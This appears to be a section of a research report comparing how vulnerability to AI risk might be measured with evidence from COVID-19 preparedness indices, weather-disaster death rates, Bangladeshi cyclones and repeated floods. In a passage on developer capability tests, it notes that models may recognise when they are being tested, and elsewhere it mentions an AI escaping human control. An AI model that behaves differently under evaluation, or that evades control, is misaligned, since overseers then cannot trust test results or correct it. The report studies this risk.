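When data are missing, researchers can ask experts. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then change their answers.

The experts rated vulnerability from 1 to 5 for seven groups of people and organisations, and for 14 sectors of the economy. Saeri and colleagues defined vulnerability as a combination of exposure and sensitivity. Exposure meant how much an organisation's people, operations and assets interact with AI systems or depend on them. Sensitivity meant how badly the organisation would suffer if the hazard occurred. This definition roughly combines what this report calls exposure and vulnerability, and the experts did not rate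 coping and recovery separately.

The information sector (publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data processing), finance and national security ranked as the most vulnerable. Health care received a high rating for some risks, such as loss of privacy and relying too much on AI. Hotels and restaurants, the arts, and a combined group of farming, mining, construction and manufacturing ranked low.

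This order makes sense for harm from the AI that an organisation uses itself, but it is less convincing for attacks. A hospital that uses no AI can still lose its records to criminals who do, yet its exposure would seem low under the study's definition. The sectors are also very broad. According to the website of MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, power companies belong to the same sector as shops and warehouses, so a planner who wanted to protect the electricity grid would learn little from the rating.

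For nearly every risk, the experts rated AI users and affected members of the public as highly or extremely vulnerable, with typical scores of 4 to 5. They gave the affected public only 2 to 3 for responsibility to act, while developers of general-purpose models, governments, regulators and standards bodies received 4 to 5. They rated the companies that supply computing power among the least vulnerable and gave them relatively little responsibility too.

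Saeri and colleagues point out that the people most vulnerable to a risk are normally not the ones most responsible for preventing it. Passengers suffer most in a plane crash, but engineers and regulators have most of the responsibility for preventing it. In aviation, laws and liability penalize the responsible people for carelessness. Similar arrangements for AI are new or don't exist, so a developer that spends more on safety bears the cost while everyone else receives most of the benefit. One expert also wanted the emphasis on "upstream" actors, and compared them to the social media platforms on which people share misinformation. These points support working on the hazard, although the study set out to measure vulnerability.

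The experts also estimated the chance of catastrophe by 2030, defined as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. For AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, the average estimate was 21% if nobody took further precautions and 12% if companies and governments took practical, cost-effective ones. The financial threshold is much easier to reach than the death threshold, which probably raises both estimates. Saeri and colleagues described the precautions only briefly, so one expert may have imagined better safeguards on models and another better-protected power stations. The nine-point difference therefore can't show whether reducing the hazard or reducing vulnerability would achieve more.

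These are opinions about events that have not happened, and experts can agree and still be wrong. Properly testing a measurement of vulnerability requires a disaster that happens after the measurement is made.

### COVID-19 as a test

The Global Health Security Index came out in October 2019, weeks before the first known cases of COVID-19. In it, the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States came first with 83.5, and Britain came second. Gandhi and colleagues took many of their figures for Australia from a later edition of the index.

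Enoch Abbey and colleagues (2020) found that the index did not predict how well OECD countries handled the early pandemic. Aitken and colleagues (2020) found that countries the index rated as better prepared reported a greater burden of COVID-19. By the end of 2021, the United States had recorded more than 800,000 deaths.

Those studies relied on reported figures, which can mislead. High-scoring countries tend to be rich and therefore have older populations, for whom COVID-19 was far more dangerous. These countries also tend to test more people and record more of their deaths.

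An invented example shows how large these effects can be. Suppose that the disease kills 5% of infected people over 65 and 0.1% of everyone else, and that it infects the same share of every age group. In a country where 20% of people are over 65, 1,080 of every 100,000 infected people die. In a country where 5% are over 65, 345 die. If the younger country records only one death in three, its official figure is 115. The older country then appears to have done more than nine times worse, although infected people of the same age faced the same risk of death in both.

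Jorge Ledesma and colleagues (2023) corrected for both problems in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19 excess mortality*. They used estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times, and adjusted them for each country's age structure. With these corrections, countries that scored higher on the index did tend to have fewer deaths. The United States remained an outlier, with many more deaths than expected from its score.

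This test is better than the early ones, but not decisive. Many poor countries register few of their deaths, so researchers have to estimate excess deaths with statistical models. Jessica Bell and Jennifer Nuzzo, who co-wrote the study, had also led work on the index. Countries with higher scores also tend to be richer and better governed, which may have saved lives for reasons unrelated to pandemic plans.

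Thomas Bollyky and colleagues (2022) reached a less favourable conclusion in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, which covered 177 countries over the first 21 months of the pandemic. They also adjusted for age and under-reporting, but looked separately at infection rates and the share of infected people who died. The Global Health Security Index and other measures of preparedness were not meaningfully associated with either. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because they used different outcomes and periods, but the index is not yet a reliable guide if its success depends on which outcome and period are chosen.

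Trust was a better predictor of infections. Countries where more people trusted the government, and especially where more people trusted one another, had fewer infections. Bollyky and colleagues calculated that there might have been about 13% fewer infections worldwide if trust in government had been at least as high everywhere as in Denmark, and about 40% fewer if trust in other people had been. These figures assume that trust caused the difference. That is plausible, since people who trust health officials are more likely to follow their advice, but trusting countries may also differ in ways that the researchers couldn't measure.

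The index's developers replied to critics that the United States had scored badly on public confidence in government and on access to health care. Those scores had little effect on the total, which also counted laboratories and emergency plans. Counting laboratories is easier than predicting whether people will stay at home when a health minister asks them to. The prototype that Gandhi and colleagues tried on Australia includes the impartiality of public services as an indicator, but not trust.

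Age explained nearly half of the variation between countries in the share of people infected with COVID-19 who died, according to Bollyky and colleagues. Researchers judging a country's preparations are right to adjust for age. But an old population is itself a vulnerability to a virus like COVID-19, and nobody could have known how much weight to give age before knowing which virus was coming. A disease that mainly killed children would have put countries with young populations in the greatest danger.

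So vulnerability can be measured before an event, but it is hard to know then which measurements matter. COVID-19 reached nearly every country, which gave researchers well over a hundred cases to compare. Disaster researchers can also use death rates to measure past vulnerability to floods and storms. AI has produced no comparable set of disasters, though smaller events could provide some evidence. For example, researchers could check whether organisations with good security ratings patched the PHP flaws sooner.

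### Whether the hazard is only easier to test

A developer can run the same test on each new model and publish the score, but nobody can start a pandemic to measure how vulnerable a country is. This difference probably explains some of the attention that the hazard receives, and the developers' rules support this. OpenAI counts a danger only if it is measurable. Anthropic is worried about AI that automates research in energy, robotics and weapons as well as in AI itself, but for now it evaluates only the automation of AI research, partly because that is "more tractable to assess".

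Developers also have better reasons for testing models, since they can change a model but not a hospital. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, takes this view in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), where he treats the possibility of using an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon as dependent on its developers' safeguards and testing. The experts in the Delphi study gave developers a high level of responsibility, which also suggests that developers should concentrate on their own products. None of this explains why governments, which can change hospitals, should take their idea of AI risk from the developers' frameworks.

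Capability tests are also less conclusive than they seem. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic judged the risk from automated research to be very low because Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do the work of its researchers. One of its tests could no longer support that conclusion, because the model scored 0.613 and Anthropic had decided that a score above 0.6 could not rule out a model equal to an entry-level researcher. Anthropic also asked 16 of its staff whether the model could replace such a researcher within three months, and none thought so. Their estimates of how much the model raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%.

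METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic (2026) had already admitted that ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". By August, according to Axios, Anthropic's most concrete tests no longer registered any improvement in its models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from that month also lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

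Even an accurate capability test would predict harm poorly, because harm depends on what happens outside the laboratory. Gandhi and colleagues say that pre-release tests have "limited predictive power" for this reason. A forecast of the damage from the PHP flaws based only on the attackers' abilities would not have accounted for the web hosts that received the fixes early.

When its tests of the hazard stopped working, Anthropic began to write long arguments about risk that combine weak tests, staff surveys and records of how people use its models. This suggests that it studies the hazard because it considers it important, not only because it was easy to measure. Relying on such evidence also weakens the excuse for leaving vulnerability out, since evidence on hospital drills and software repairs is no more uncertain than a survey of 16 employees.

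## What deaths in natural disasters show

Nobody can yet test a measure of vulnerability against a series of AI catastrophes, but floods, storms and earthquakes happen every year, and researchers can estimate how many people each one reached and count how many it killed. Events of similar strength kill very different shares of the people they reach, so the hazard alone doesn't determine the harm. It is harder to tell how much of the difference comes from vulnerability and how much from things researchers couldn't measure.

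### Death rates from extreme weather

The broadest attempt to measure this comes from Formetta and Feyen (2019), in *Empirical evidence of declining global vulnerability to climate-related hazards*. They define human vulnerability as a death rate:

Mortality rate = People killed / People exposed

The study measures economic vulnerability by a loss rate, the damage divided by the GDP of the exposed area. Its figures for deaths and damage come from a database kept by the reinsurance company Munich Re. The database covers 16,412 floods, storms, droughts, heatwaves and cold spells between 1980 and 2016, which killed about 815,000 people and caused $2.6 trillion of damage.

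The database gives the centre of each event but not its extent, so Formetta and Feyen estimated how many people each event reached. They drew a circle around the centre and counted the people inside it, using population maps adjusted to the year of the event. Since no single size suits both a flash flood and a drought, they repeated the calculation with radii of 50, 100, 200 and 400 km. For river and coastal floods, they counted only the people inside the circle who lived on a flood plain.

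A disaster's mortality rate depends heavily on the area measured. In April 1991 Cyclone Gorky killed about 139,000 people in Bangladesh, and more than 13 million lived in the affected areas, according to *Increasing the provision of mental health care for vulnerable, disaster-affected people*. That is about 107 deaths per 10,000 people. On the island of Kutubdia alone, the storm killed more than 20,000 of 110,000 inhabitants, or over 1,800 per 10,000, which is about 17 times the rate for the affected areas as a whole.

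Formetta and Feyen argue that errors of this kind should not affect the trend, as long as the circles are no more likely to be too large in one decade than in another. They found that rates fell whichever radius they used. Between 1980–1989 and 2007–2016, the average mortality rate fell about 6.5-fold and the loss rate nearly 5-fold. Most of the improvement came early, and then the rates levelled off. Poorer countries improved faster than richer ones. Their mortality rate was about 11 times that of richer countries in the 1980s and 4.4 times in 2007–2016. The remaining gap was only 1.5-fold for general floods, but 9-fold for coastal floods and for windstorms.

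Total deaths showed no clear trend over the same period, and damage rose by about $2.6 billion a year. Events struck areas with more people and property than before, and this growing exposure offset much of the benefit of falling vulnerability.

The calculation also doesn't account for how strong each event was. The northern Bay of Bengal is shaped like a funnel, which makes storm surges higher, so some of the 9-fold gap for coastal floods may come from deeper water rather than weaker houses. Comparing two events in the same place helps with this problem, and researchers have done this for floods and droughts. Using GDP in the loss rate is another weakness, because GDP measures a year's income rather than the value of the buildings at risk. When an economy moves from factories to services, its GDP can grow without much increase in the property a flood could destroy.

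Changes in reporting are probably a bigger problem. Formetta and Feyen built their trend from the event with the median mortality rate in each year. Suppose a country records three floods in 1985, with rates of 1, 5 and 20 deaths per 10,000. The median is 5. In 2015 it has three identical floods, but officials now also record four small ones, with rates of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The median falls tenfold, to 0.5, although nobody is safer.

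Something like this may well have happened. Formetta and Feyen's trend line implies that the number of recorded events per year grew roughly fivefold between 1980 and 2016, and the weather can't have changed that much. *Predicting hazards of climate extremes* (2025) attributes a similar rise in Europe partly to better reporting and partly to a growing number of small and medium losses. Formetta and Feyen compared their figures with EM-DAT, a public disaster database, and found similar death totals. That makes it less likely that an insurer's focus on insured property distorted the results, but both databases could have missed small events in the 1980s.

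Heatwaves were the main exception to the pattern, since richer countries appeared more vulnerable to them. Formetta and Feyen suspect that poorer countries fail to record many heat deaths. If so, the true gap between rich and poor countries is wider than it appears in the data. Separate studies of river floods and storm surges also found falling death rates. Vulnerability to most weather hazards has therefore almost certainly declined, but the figure of 6.5 is much less certain.

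### The deadliest events

B. B. Cael's *Climate Hazard Mortality* (2025) avoids part of the reporting problem by studying only the deadliest floods, storms and spells of extreme temperature since 1988, nearly 2,000 in all. Even in 1988, officials are unlikely to have overlooked a flood that killed hundreds of people, though they might have missed one that killed two.

One part of the statistical model estimates how often events pass a threshold number of deaths, and the other estimates by how much. *Climate-Related Disasters and the Death Toll* (2021) similarly separates frequency from severity, because the annual death toll can rise when disasters become more common or when each one kills more people.

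Deadly floods and storms in Asia became rarer and less deadly. Even the fall in their number can be a sign of lower vulnerability, because storms that kill hardly anyone drop out of the data. By a conservative estimate, lower vulnerability saved 350,000 lives in Asia, with a 95% confidence interval of 220,000 to 560,000. The interval covers statistical uncertainty about the trend, but not the possibility that something other than vulnerability caused it. The University of Chicago's *What decades of data reveal about climate disaster deaths* reports that the study's most plausible explanation was economic development, better infrastructure, early warnings and emergency response. It is hard to think of another explanation large enough, since Asia's growing population and warming climate should both have increased deaths.

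The results for other continents are less encouraging. Deadly floods and storms became more frequent in Africa, apparently because more people now live on land that floods. In Europe, deaths from extreme temperatures increased because heatwaves became more common relative to cold spells. The study therefore found that the main change was in vulnerability on one continent, exposure on another and the hazard on a third.

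It also found one extreme outlier, Storm Daniel, which brought down two old dams above the Libyan city of Derna in September 2023 and killed thousands of people. Cael estimates that Africa should expect a flood or storm that deadly only about once in two centuries.

A few rare events account for a large share of all disaster deaths. Two heatwaves, in Europe in 2003 and in Russia in 2010, killed about 124,000 people, which is 15% of the deaths from all 16,412 events in Formetta and Feyen's study. The 1970 cyclone in the Bhola region of what is now Bangladesh caused about 13% of the more than 2.3 million deaths from weather disasters worldwide between 1970 and 2025, according to an AFP analysis published by SpaceDaily. Financial losses are also concentrated in a few events. According to *Predicting hazards of climate extremes*, the costliest 5% of events in the EU caused 64% of the losses,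 and the cheapest 75% caused 7%.

The choice of starting year can make progress look much larger or smaller than it was. Pielke (2025), in *Congratulations World!*, puts the worldwide death rate from extreme weather at more than 80 per million people in 1970 and less than 0.8 in 2025. That is a hundredfold fall, but 1970 was the year of the Bhola cyclone. In 1980 the rate was about 3 per million, so the fall from that year was less than fourfold. In 2008, when Cyclone Nargis struck Myanmar, the rate rose to about 21. Pielke acknowledges that luck played a part in the low recent figures. He also notes that records from before 2000 missed many deaths, so the real improvement may have been larger.

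Giant events like these barely affect the median that Formetta and Feyen use. This keeps their trend steady, but it means they measured vulnerability to a typical disaster, which could become much less deadly while the worst disasters killed as many people as ever. Cael's results are therefore more relevant to catastrophe, though even in that study only a few events were as large as Nargis.

### Income, institutions and corruption

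*The death toll from natural disasters* (2005), by the economist Matthew Kahn, compares major earthquakes in India and the United States between 1980 and 2002. India had 14, which killed 32,117 people, while the United States had 18, which killed 143. Across all kinds of natural disaster in 73 countries, Kahn found that richer countries had just as many disasters as poorer ones but fewer deaths. Democracies and countries with better institutions also had fewer deaths. *Have natural disasters become deadlier?* also compares countries, and likewise finds that income has no effect on how often disasters strike and that poor countries lose more lives. It concludes that countries can save many lives by learning from earlier disasters.

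These studies rule out the idea that poor countries lose more people simply because they have more disasters, but they don't identify which advantage of being rich saves lives. A country that gets richer tends to acquire stronger houses, better roads, more hospitals, more schooling and weather radar at about the same time, and its government usually becomes more capable too. A correlation with income is therefore little help in deciding whether to pay for hospitals or for radar.

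In the most widely quoted comparison, from the IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers*, floods, droughts and storms between 2010 and 2020 killed 15 times as many people in highly vulnerable regions as in regions with very low vulnerability. *Poverty, Livelihoods and Sustainable Development* (Birkmann, Liwenga and colleagues, 2022), the chapter behind this figure, explains that it compares average deaths per event. The first group includes countries such as Haiti, Somalia and Afghanistan, and the second includes Canada, Sweden and the UK. For the next most vulnerable group, which includes India, Pakistan and the Philippines, the ratio was nine.

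Deaths per event is a cruder measure than Formetta and Feyen's because it doesn't account for how many people the event reached. A flood in Nigeria may reach far more people than one in Sweden, so the 15-fold gap includes differences in exposure. Formetta and Feyen's 4.4-fold gap allows for exposure, but they divided the world into only two income groups, so the gap is smaller than it would be between the richest and poorest countries. The IPCC's comparison is also slightly circular. To rank countries by vulnerability, the researchers averaged two indices, at least one of which includes the number of people affected by hazards. A country that has suffered badly in disasters is therefore more likely to count as vulnerable.

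In *Corruption kills*, Ambraseys and Bilham (2011) tried to separate the effect of corruption on earthquake deaths from the effect of poverty. Corruption matters in construction because each stage of the work hides the one before. A builder can leave out half of the steel and bribe an inspector not to look, and nobody can see what is missing once the concrete has set. Since poor countries also tend to be corrupt, Ambraseys and Bilham calculated how corrupt a country would normally be at its level of income and identified the countries that were more corrupt than that. About 83% of deaths from building collapse in earthquakes between 1980 and 2010 occurred in those countries.

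The figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the people near dangerous faults live in those countries. If half of them do, the death rate there is 83 / 17, or about 4.9 times as high as elsewhere. If three-quarters of them do, it is (83 / 75) / (17 / 25), or about 1.6 times as high. Ambraseys and Bilham had no corruption scores from before 1995, so they assumed that countries were about as corrupt in the 1980s as they were later. They accept that their correlation can't fully separate corruption from poverty, and say that the figures have "no predictive value". Honest government would take a long time to reduce deaths, because people would go on living in badly built houses from earlier decades.

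### Haiti and Chile

The 2010 earthquakes in Haiti and Chile look like the clearest evidence that vulnerability affects death tolls, since Chile's was stronger but killed far fewer people. Published estimates of the deaths in Haiti range from fewer than 85,000 to 300,000. Ambraseys and Bilham think the lowest, which came from an investigative count, is probably accurate. Even 85,000 is about 150 times the roughly 550 deaths in Chile.

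Chile had a strict code for earthquake-resistant buildings and enforced it, partly by making a building's first owner liable for structural failures for ten years. Haiti had no effective building code, and many people in its capital lived under heavy concrete roofs on thin, poorly reinforced columns. The economist Ed Glaeser, quoted by the Australian news site Crikey, credits Chile's more capable government for the difference. But Chile's navy failed to give a proper tsunami warning, and the waves killed more than a hundred people.

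Magnitude measures the size of an earthquake at its source, not how violently a particular house shakes. The Haitian earthquake began about 13 km underground and only 25 km from Port-au-Prince. The Chilean one began about 35 km underground, off the coast, and roughly 100 km from the city of Concepción. Many people in Port-au-Prince may therefore have felt shaking as strong as people in Chilean cities did, despite the lower magnitude. The difference in magnitude doesn't show that Chile withstood a hazard hundreds of times as great. But if the shaking was roughly equal, it can't explain why 150 times as many people died in Haiti.

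Timing also can't explain why the Haitian earthquake killed more people than the Chilean one. Ambraseys and Bilham say that an earthquake on a winter night is likely to kill two to five times as many people as one on a summer morning, because more people are indoors. The Chilean earthquake struck at half past three in the morning, though in summer, and the Haitian one struck in the late afternoon.

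Ambraseys and Bilham prefer to compare Haiti with New Zealand, where an earthquake of the same magnitude killed nobody in September 2010. Less than six weeks after their article came out, a smaller earthquake, of magnitude 6.2, struck New Zealand much closer to the centre of Christchurch and killed 185 people. The country was no poorer or more corrupt than it had been in September, and most of the buildings were the same, but the shaking in the city was stronger and came at lunchtime on a working day instead of before dawn. So New Zealand's earlier escape was partly due to luck. Vulnerability still had a large effect, because 115 of the 185 died in one office building, and a royal commission later found that the city council should not have approved its design.

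### Cyclones in Bangladesh

Bangladesh allows a comparison within one country over fifty years.

| Cyclone | Deaths in Bangladesh | Other influences on the number of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Bhola, 1970 | About 300,000 | The surge came at night, near high tide |
| Gorky, 1991 | About 139,000 | A stronger storm than Bhola; the surge also came at night |
| Sidr, 2007 | About 3,500 | It arrived near low tide, and a mangrove forest took part of the surge |
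| Amphan, 2020 | About 20 | Its centre came ashore in India |

The measures credited with the improvement are fairly simple. After the Bhola cyclone, the government and the Red Crescent set up the Cyclone Preparedness Programme, which *Building Resilience from the Grassroots* (Haque, Haider and colleagues, 2022) describes. The programme has about 76,000 volunteers, with ten women and ten men in each of 3,801 village units. When a cyclone approaches, they warn people with megaphones and hand-held sirens, then help disabled and frail elderly people, pregnant women and children reach a shelter. The volunteers rely on forecasts from the national weather service, which also reaches people through radio, mosques and, since 2009, recorded messages that anyone can hear by phone.

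*Non-evacuation to cyclone shelters and the imperative of implementing disaster-resilient community-based housing* reports that the government built 132 two-storey shelters after cyclones in 1960 and 1961 killed about 20,000 people. There were far too few shelters in 1970 and still too few in 1991, when about 139,000 people died even though the volunteer programme was nearly twenty years old. A survey of survivors' households by Bern and colleagues (1993), *Risk factors for mortality in the Bangladesh cyclone of 1991*, found that about 22% of the people who did not reach a brick or concrete building died, while everyone who took refuge in one survived. The people who reached one may have been fitter or have lived further from the sea, but this is unlikely to explain such a large difference. A warning was not much use to people who had nowhere to go. The government and foreign donors built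 many more shelters afterwards.

The benefit also depended on who could use the shelters. *Lived-Experience of Women's Well-Being in the Cyclone Shelters of Coastal Bangladesh* reports that women made up 93% of the dead in 1991 and almost 83% in 2007. The 1991 figure probably includes children, since the same study reports that all 50 people who died in a 2013 storm were women or children. Many women delayed leaving because custom required them to stay indoors, away from men outside the family, and to look after children and elderly relatives. Men and women in the same village faced the same storm, so differences in wind or water can't explain much of this gap.

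The fall from 300,000 deaths to 20 exaggerates what preparation achieved. *A comprehensive review on sustainable coastal zone management in Bangladesh* lists the two figures in a single series, but Amphan had weakened before landfall and mostly hit India. Sidr is a fairer comparison because it was a very powerful storm that hit Bangladesh directly, although the tide and the mangroves helped limit deaths. It killed about one-fortieth as many people as Gorky. Even if the tide and the mangroves cut deaths by a factor of four, a tenfold reduction would remain.

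Haque and colleagues credit the volunteers with much of this, along with better infrastructure and shelters. The lead author works for the programme and so has an interest in its reputation. Incomes and literacy also rose. But death tolls were already low when Bangladesh's average income was still below $2,000 a year, so the country did not have to become rich first. Bangladesh is therefore better evidence for particular measures than any comparison between rich and poor countries.

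### What carries over to AI

A hazard's strength does not alone determine how much harm it does. There is no obvious reason for AI to be an exception when it helps people do familiar kinds of damage, such as ransomware attacks. The Bangladeshi case suggests looking for measures that work together, since early warning of a cyberattack will not help a hospital much if its staff have no paper procedures to fall back on.

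How much of a difference in harm a factor explains depends on how much that factor varies, so vulnerability does not always matter more than the hazard. If storms in two countries differ twofold in strength and the countries differ 15-fold in vulnerability, vulnerability explains most of the difference in deaths. But suppose a new AI model makes attacks on hospitals 100 times as frequent, and the best-prepared hospital suffers one-fifteenth as much harm from each attack as the worst-prepared one. The best-prepared hospital would then suffer nearly seven times (100 / 15) as much harm as the worst-prepared one did before the model came out.

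The IPCC concludes that near-term climate risks depend more on changes in vulnerability and exposure than on differences between emissions paths. All the paths lead to similar temperatures over the next decade or two, so the hazard hardly varies between them. After 2040 the temperatures diverge, and the IPCC expects losses to grow with every increment of warming. Someone who looked only at the near term could wrongly conclude that cutting emissions is unimportant.

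Data on disaster deaths also can't show whether money is better spent on reducing the hazard or reducing vulnerability, because nobody has been able to weaken earthquakes or cyclones and count the lives saved. They are of little use for hazards that hardly anyone survives, such as the gas cloud at Lake Nyos and perhaps an AI that had escaped human control.

Finally, most of the improvement came from experience with recurring hazards. Bangladesh had deadly cyclones in 1960, 1961, 1970 and 1991 before its death tolls fell for good, and each one gave officials a chance to see what had gone wrong. Banks and hospitals can learn similarly from repeated cyberattacks. They could learn much less in advance about an AI catastrophe far larger than anything before it.

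## Protection and recovery when an event is larger than any before

An AI catastrophe would be much larger than anything the affected society had experienced or designed its defences for. Floods and droughts occasionally pose a milder version of this problem, when the second one to strike a place is far stronger than the first. Researchers can then check whether the lessons of the first event were enough for the second.

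### When the second event is stronger

Kreibich, Van Loon and colleagues (2022), in *The challenge of unprecedented floods and droughts in risk management*, compared 45 pairs of events from between 1947 and 2019, 26 of floods and 19 of droughts. Both events in a pair struck the same area, on average 16 years apart. The researchers scored how hazard, exposure, vulnerability and harm had changed between the two, from −2 for a large fall to +2 for a large rise, and usually counted a change of more than about 50% as large. Comparing a place with its own past avoids many of the problems of comparing Haiti with Chile, although a city can change a good deal in 16 years.

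Vulnerability fell in 80% of the pairs, which fits the long-run fall in death rates from extreme weather. For floods, the change in harm correlated with the changes in hazard (0.64), vulnerability (0.60) and exposure (0.55). (A correlation of 1 between harm and hazard would mean that ranking the pairs by either change gave the same order.) For droughts, the change in harm also correlated with the changes in hazard and exposure, but its correlation with vulnerability was not statistically significant, possibly because measures against drought can move the harm elsewhere, as when irrigating crops leaves less drinking water.

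These results don't support the common claim that outcomes depend more on vulnerability than on the hazard. That claim rests partly on an earlier study of eight pairs of floods. *Adaptation to flood risk* (Kreibich, Di Baldassarre and colleagues, 2017) found large reductions in vulnerability in all eight, but the pairs had been chosen because the second flood did much less damage. In the larger data set, vulnerability also fell in nine of the 13 pairs in which harm increased, so reducing vulnerability doesn't guarantee less harm.

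The three correlations don't prove that the factors matter equally either. Larger floods reach more houses, so hazard and exposure tend to rise together, and only five of the 45 pairs had a change in just one factor. Vulnerability had also fallen in all eight pairs where the hazard stayed the same and harm fell, which is some evidence that it matters.

In seven pairs, the second event was much more hazardous than the first. Kreibich's supplementary tables give the scores for each.

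| Place and events | Exposure | Vulnerability | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malmö, Sweden: floods of 2010 and 2014 | Much higher | No change | Much higher |
| Cape Town: droughts of 2003–2004 and 2015–2017 | Slightly higher | Slightly lower | Much higher |
| Corigliano-Rossano, Italy: floods of 2000 and 2015 | Slightly higher | Slightly lower | Slightly higher |
| North Carolina: droughts of 2000–2002 and 2007–2009 | Slightly higher | Slightly lower | Slightly higher |
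| Melbourne: droughts of 1982–1983 and 2001–2009 | Slightly higher | No change | Slightly higher |
| Raam river, Netherlands: droughts of 2003 and 2018–2019 | No change | Slightly lower | Slightly higher |
| Ho Chi Minh City: floods of 2010 and 2016 | Slightly lower | Slightly lower | No change |

Harm increased in six of the seven cases. In Malmö, rain of an intensity expected about once in 135 years overwhelmed the sewers and caused €66 million in damage, compared with €6 million in the earlier flood. Melbourne had built a reservoir that increased its storage capacity by 250%, but still suffered more in its second drought. Cape Town had added a dam and eventually limited people to 50 litres of water a day, but its water reserves fell almost to zero and farms shed about 35,000 jobs. Ho Chi Minh City, where harm stayed the same, was the only one of the seven to reduce its exposure.

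Smaller increases in the hazard were easier to manage. In the 11 pairs where the second event was only slightly stronger, harm increased in five, stayed the same in four and fell in two. With so few cases, the contrast could be due to chance. If the size of the increase made no difference, a contrast at least this strong would still appear about 11% of the time.

Vulnerability fell by a large amount in only five of the 45 pairs. Harm fell in all five, but the second event was never stronger than the first. The study therefore shows that modest preparation tends to fail against a much larger event, but it couldn't test whether ambitious preparation would do better.

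Kreibich and colleagues count levees and reservoirs as ways to reduce the hazard, and early warning as a way to reduce vulnerability. They attribute the failures partly to levees, sewers and reservoirs that reached their limits, and partly to people's habit of preparing for the last disaster they lived through. Because measures to reduce the hazard also failed, the findings are not simply evidence for concentrating on the hazard. Safeguards on AI models could fail in the same way if developers test them only against the attackers they have already encountered.

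### Barcelona and the Danube

In two places, a second flood did less harm than the first despite being stronger. A flood in Barcelona cost €33.6 million in 1995, and another cost €3.5 million in 2018. Floods on the Danube in Germany and Austria cost €4 billion in 2002 and €2.32 billion in 2013, although the peak flow at one gauge was 31% higher in 2013. In both places, governments built new defences and reorganised flood warning and emergency response.

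The Barcelona result may be weaker than it looks. The 1995 storm dropped 38 mm of rain in four hours, while the 2018 storm dropped 45 mm over 21 hours, so the average rate in 2018 was less than a quarter as high. Sewers cope better with slow rain. But the researchers still scored the 2018 flood as slightly more severe, and that storm may have included short, intense bursts that the average doesn't show.

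The score may understate the Danube result. The 2013 flood reached a higher level in the German city of Passau than any since 1501, so residents could not remember a larger one. It was left out of the group of much more hazardous events only because the increase in peak flow was modest. A dyke failed and 24 square kilometres around Deggendorf flooded, but total damage still fell, presumably in part because of the better warnings.

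In both cases, protection cost more than the fall in damage from the first flood to the second. Barcelona spent about €136 million on construction alone, roughly four and a half times its saving. Germany and Austria spent about €3.6 billion, a little over twice theirs. The true savings were probably larger, since the second floods would have done more damage than the first if nobody had prepared, and the new defences will work in later floods too. But both places decided to spend the money after a costly flood, whereas governments would have to pay for protection against an AI catastrophe before the first one happened.

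### Design limits and heavy tails

A levee keeps out floods that stay below its top, but may do very little against one that rises above it. The value of building it higher therefore depends on how quickly floods become rarer as they get larger. Suppose that on one river, the chance of a flood exceeding a given height halves with each extra metre. Raising a levee from 4 metres to 8 then cuts the expected number of failures by 15/16, or about 94%.

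Some hazards have a *heavy tail*, which means that very large events are much less rare than this. A common way to describe one is:

Chance that an event exceeds size *h* = *C* × *h*⁻ᵃ

Here *C* is a constant, and *a* determines how quickly large events become rare. Doubling the height of a defence multiplies the chance of failure by 2⁻ᵃ.

| Value of *a* | Fall in failures if the defence is twice as high | Height needed to halve failures |
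|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 1.4 times |
| 1 | 50% | 2 times |
| 0.5 | 29% | 4 times |

A defence that would be an excellent investment at the top of the table may be a poor one at the bottom. When *a* is 1 or less, the largest events also dominate expected harm, because events ten times as large are at most ten times as rare and so contribute at least as much to the total. A catastrophe can't kill more people than exist, so harm has a ceiling, but when *a* is this low most of the expected harm lies close to that ceiling. Nobody knows the right value of *a* for AI, or whether the formula fits AI.

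Even for floods, engineers can badly misjudge how large the rare ones will be. When Libya built the two dams above Derna in the 1970s, engineers estimated that a once-in-1,000-years flood would bring 14 million cubic metres of water. A study in 2003 raised the estimate to 67 million. *Anatomy of a foreseeable disaster* (Armon, Shmilovitz and Dente, 2025) puts the flood of September 2023 at about 39 million and the larger dam's capacity at about 22 million. By the first estimate, a flood of that size was close to impossible. Armon and colleagues think such a flood should be expected every 30 to 50 years, though they also cite an estimate that rainfall like that occurs about once in 600 years.

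The dams then made the flood worse. In computer simulations, their collapse made the peak flow eight times as high as it would have been in the same storm without dams, and put almost 20 times as many buildings in the path of destructive currents. A failed defence can do more harm than no defence, at least in the event that breaks it. Judging the dams overall would also require counting the smaller floods they stopped over about 50 years.

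*How to stop being surprised by unprecedented weather* (Kelder, Heinrich and colleagues, 2025) explains that a few decades of records can systematically understate how bad the weather can get. Oxford has measured its rainfall since 1767, and its wettest month by a wide margin was September 1774. Someone with records only from 1800 onward would not know that such a month was possible.

Meteorologists can partly make up for short records with models based on physics. The highest temperature measured at Eindhoven in the Netherlands is 40.4 °C, from July 2019. Simulations suggest that the same heatwave would reach up to 45 °C in a world 2 °C warmer, so the city can plan for temperatures above its record. People who study AI catastrophe have neither a long record nor an equivalent of physics on which to base models. Detailed scenarios such as *AI 2027* are probably the nearest they have to a simulation,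 but a scenario describes only one way events could go.

A good forecast may not be enough either. Floods hit Nepal in October 2021, after the monsoon season normally ends, and killed more than 120 people. Kelder and colleagues report anecdotal evidence that people at first disbelieved the official warnings because they didn't think a flood could come so late in the year.

### The levee effect

Protection can also change where people live. A new levee makes the land behind it seem safe, so people build there, and a flood that overtops the levee reaches more houses than it would have before. Researchers call this the levee effect.

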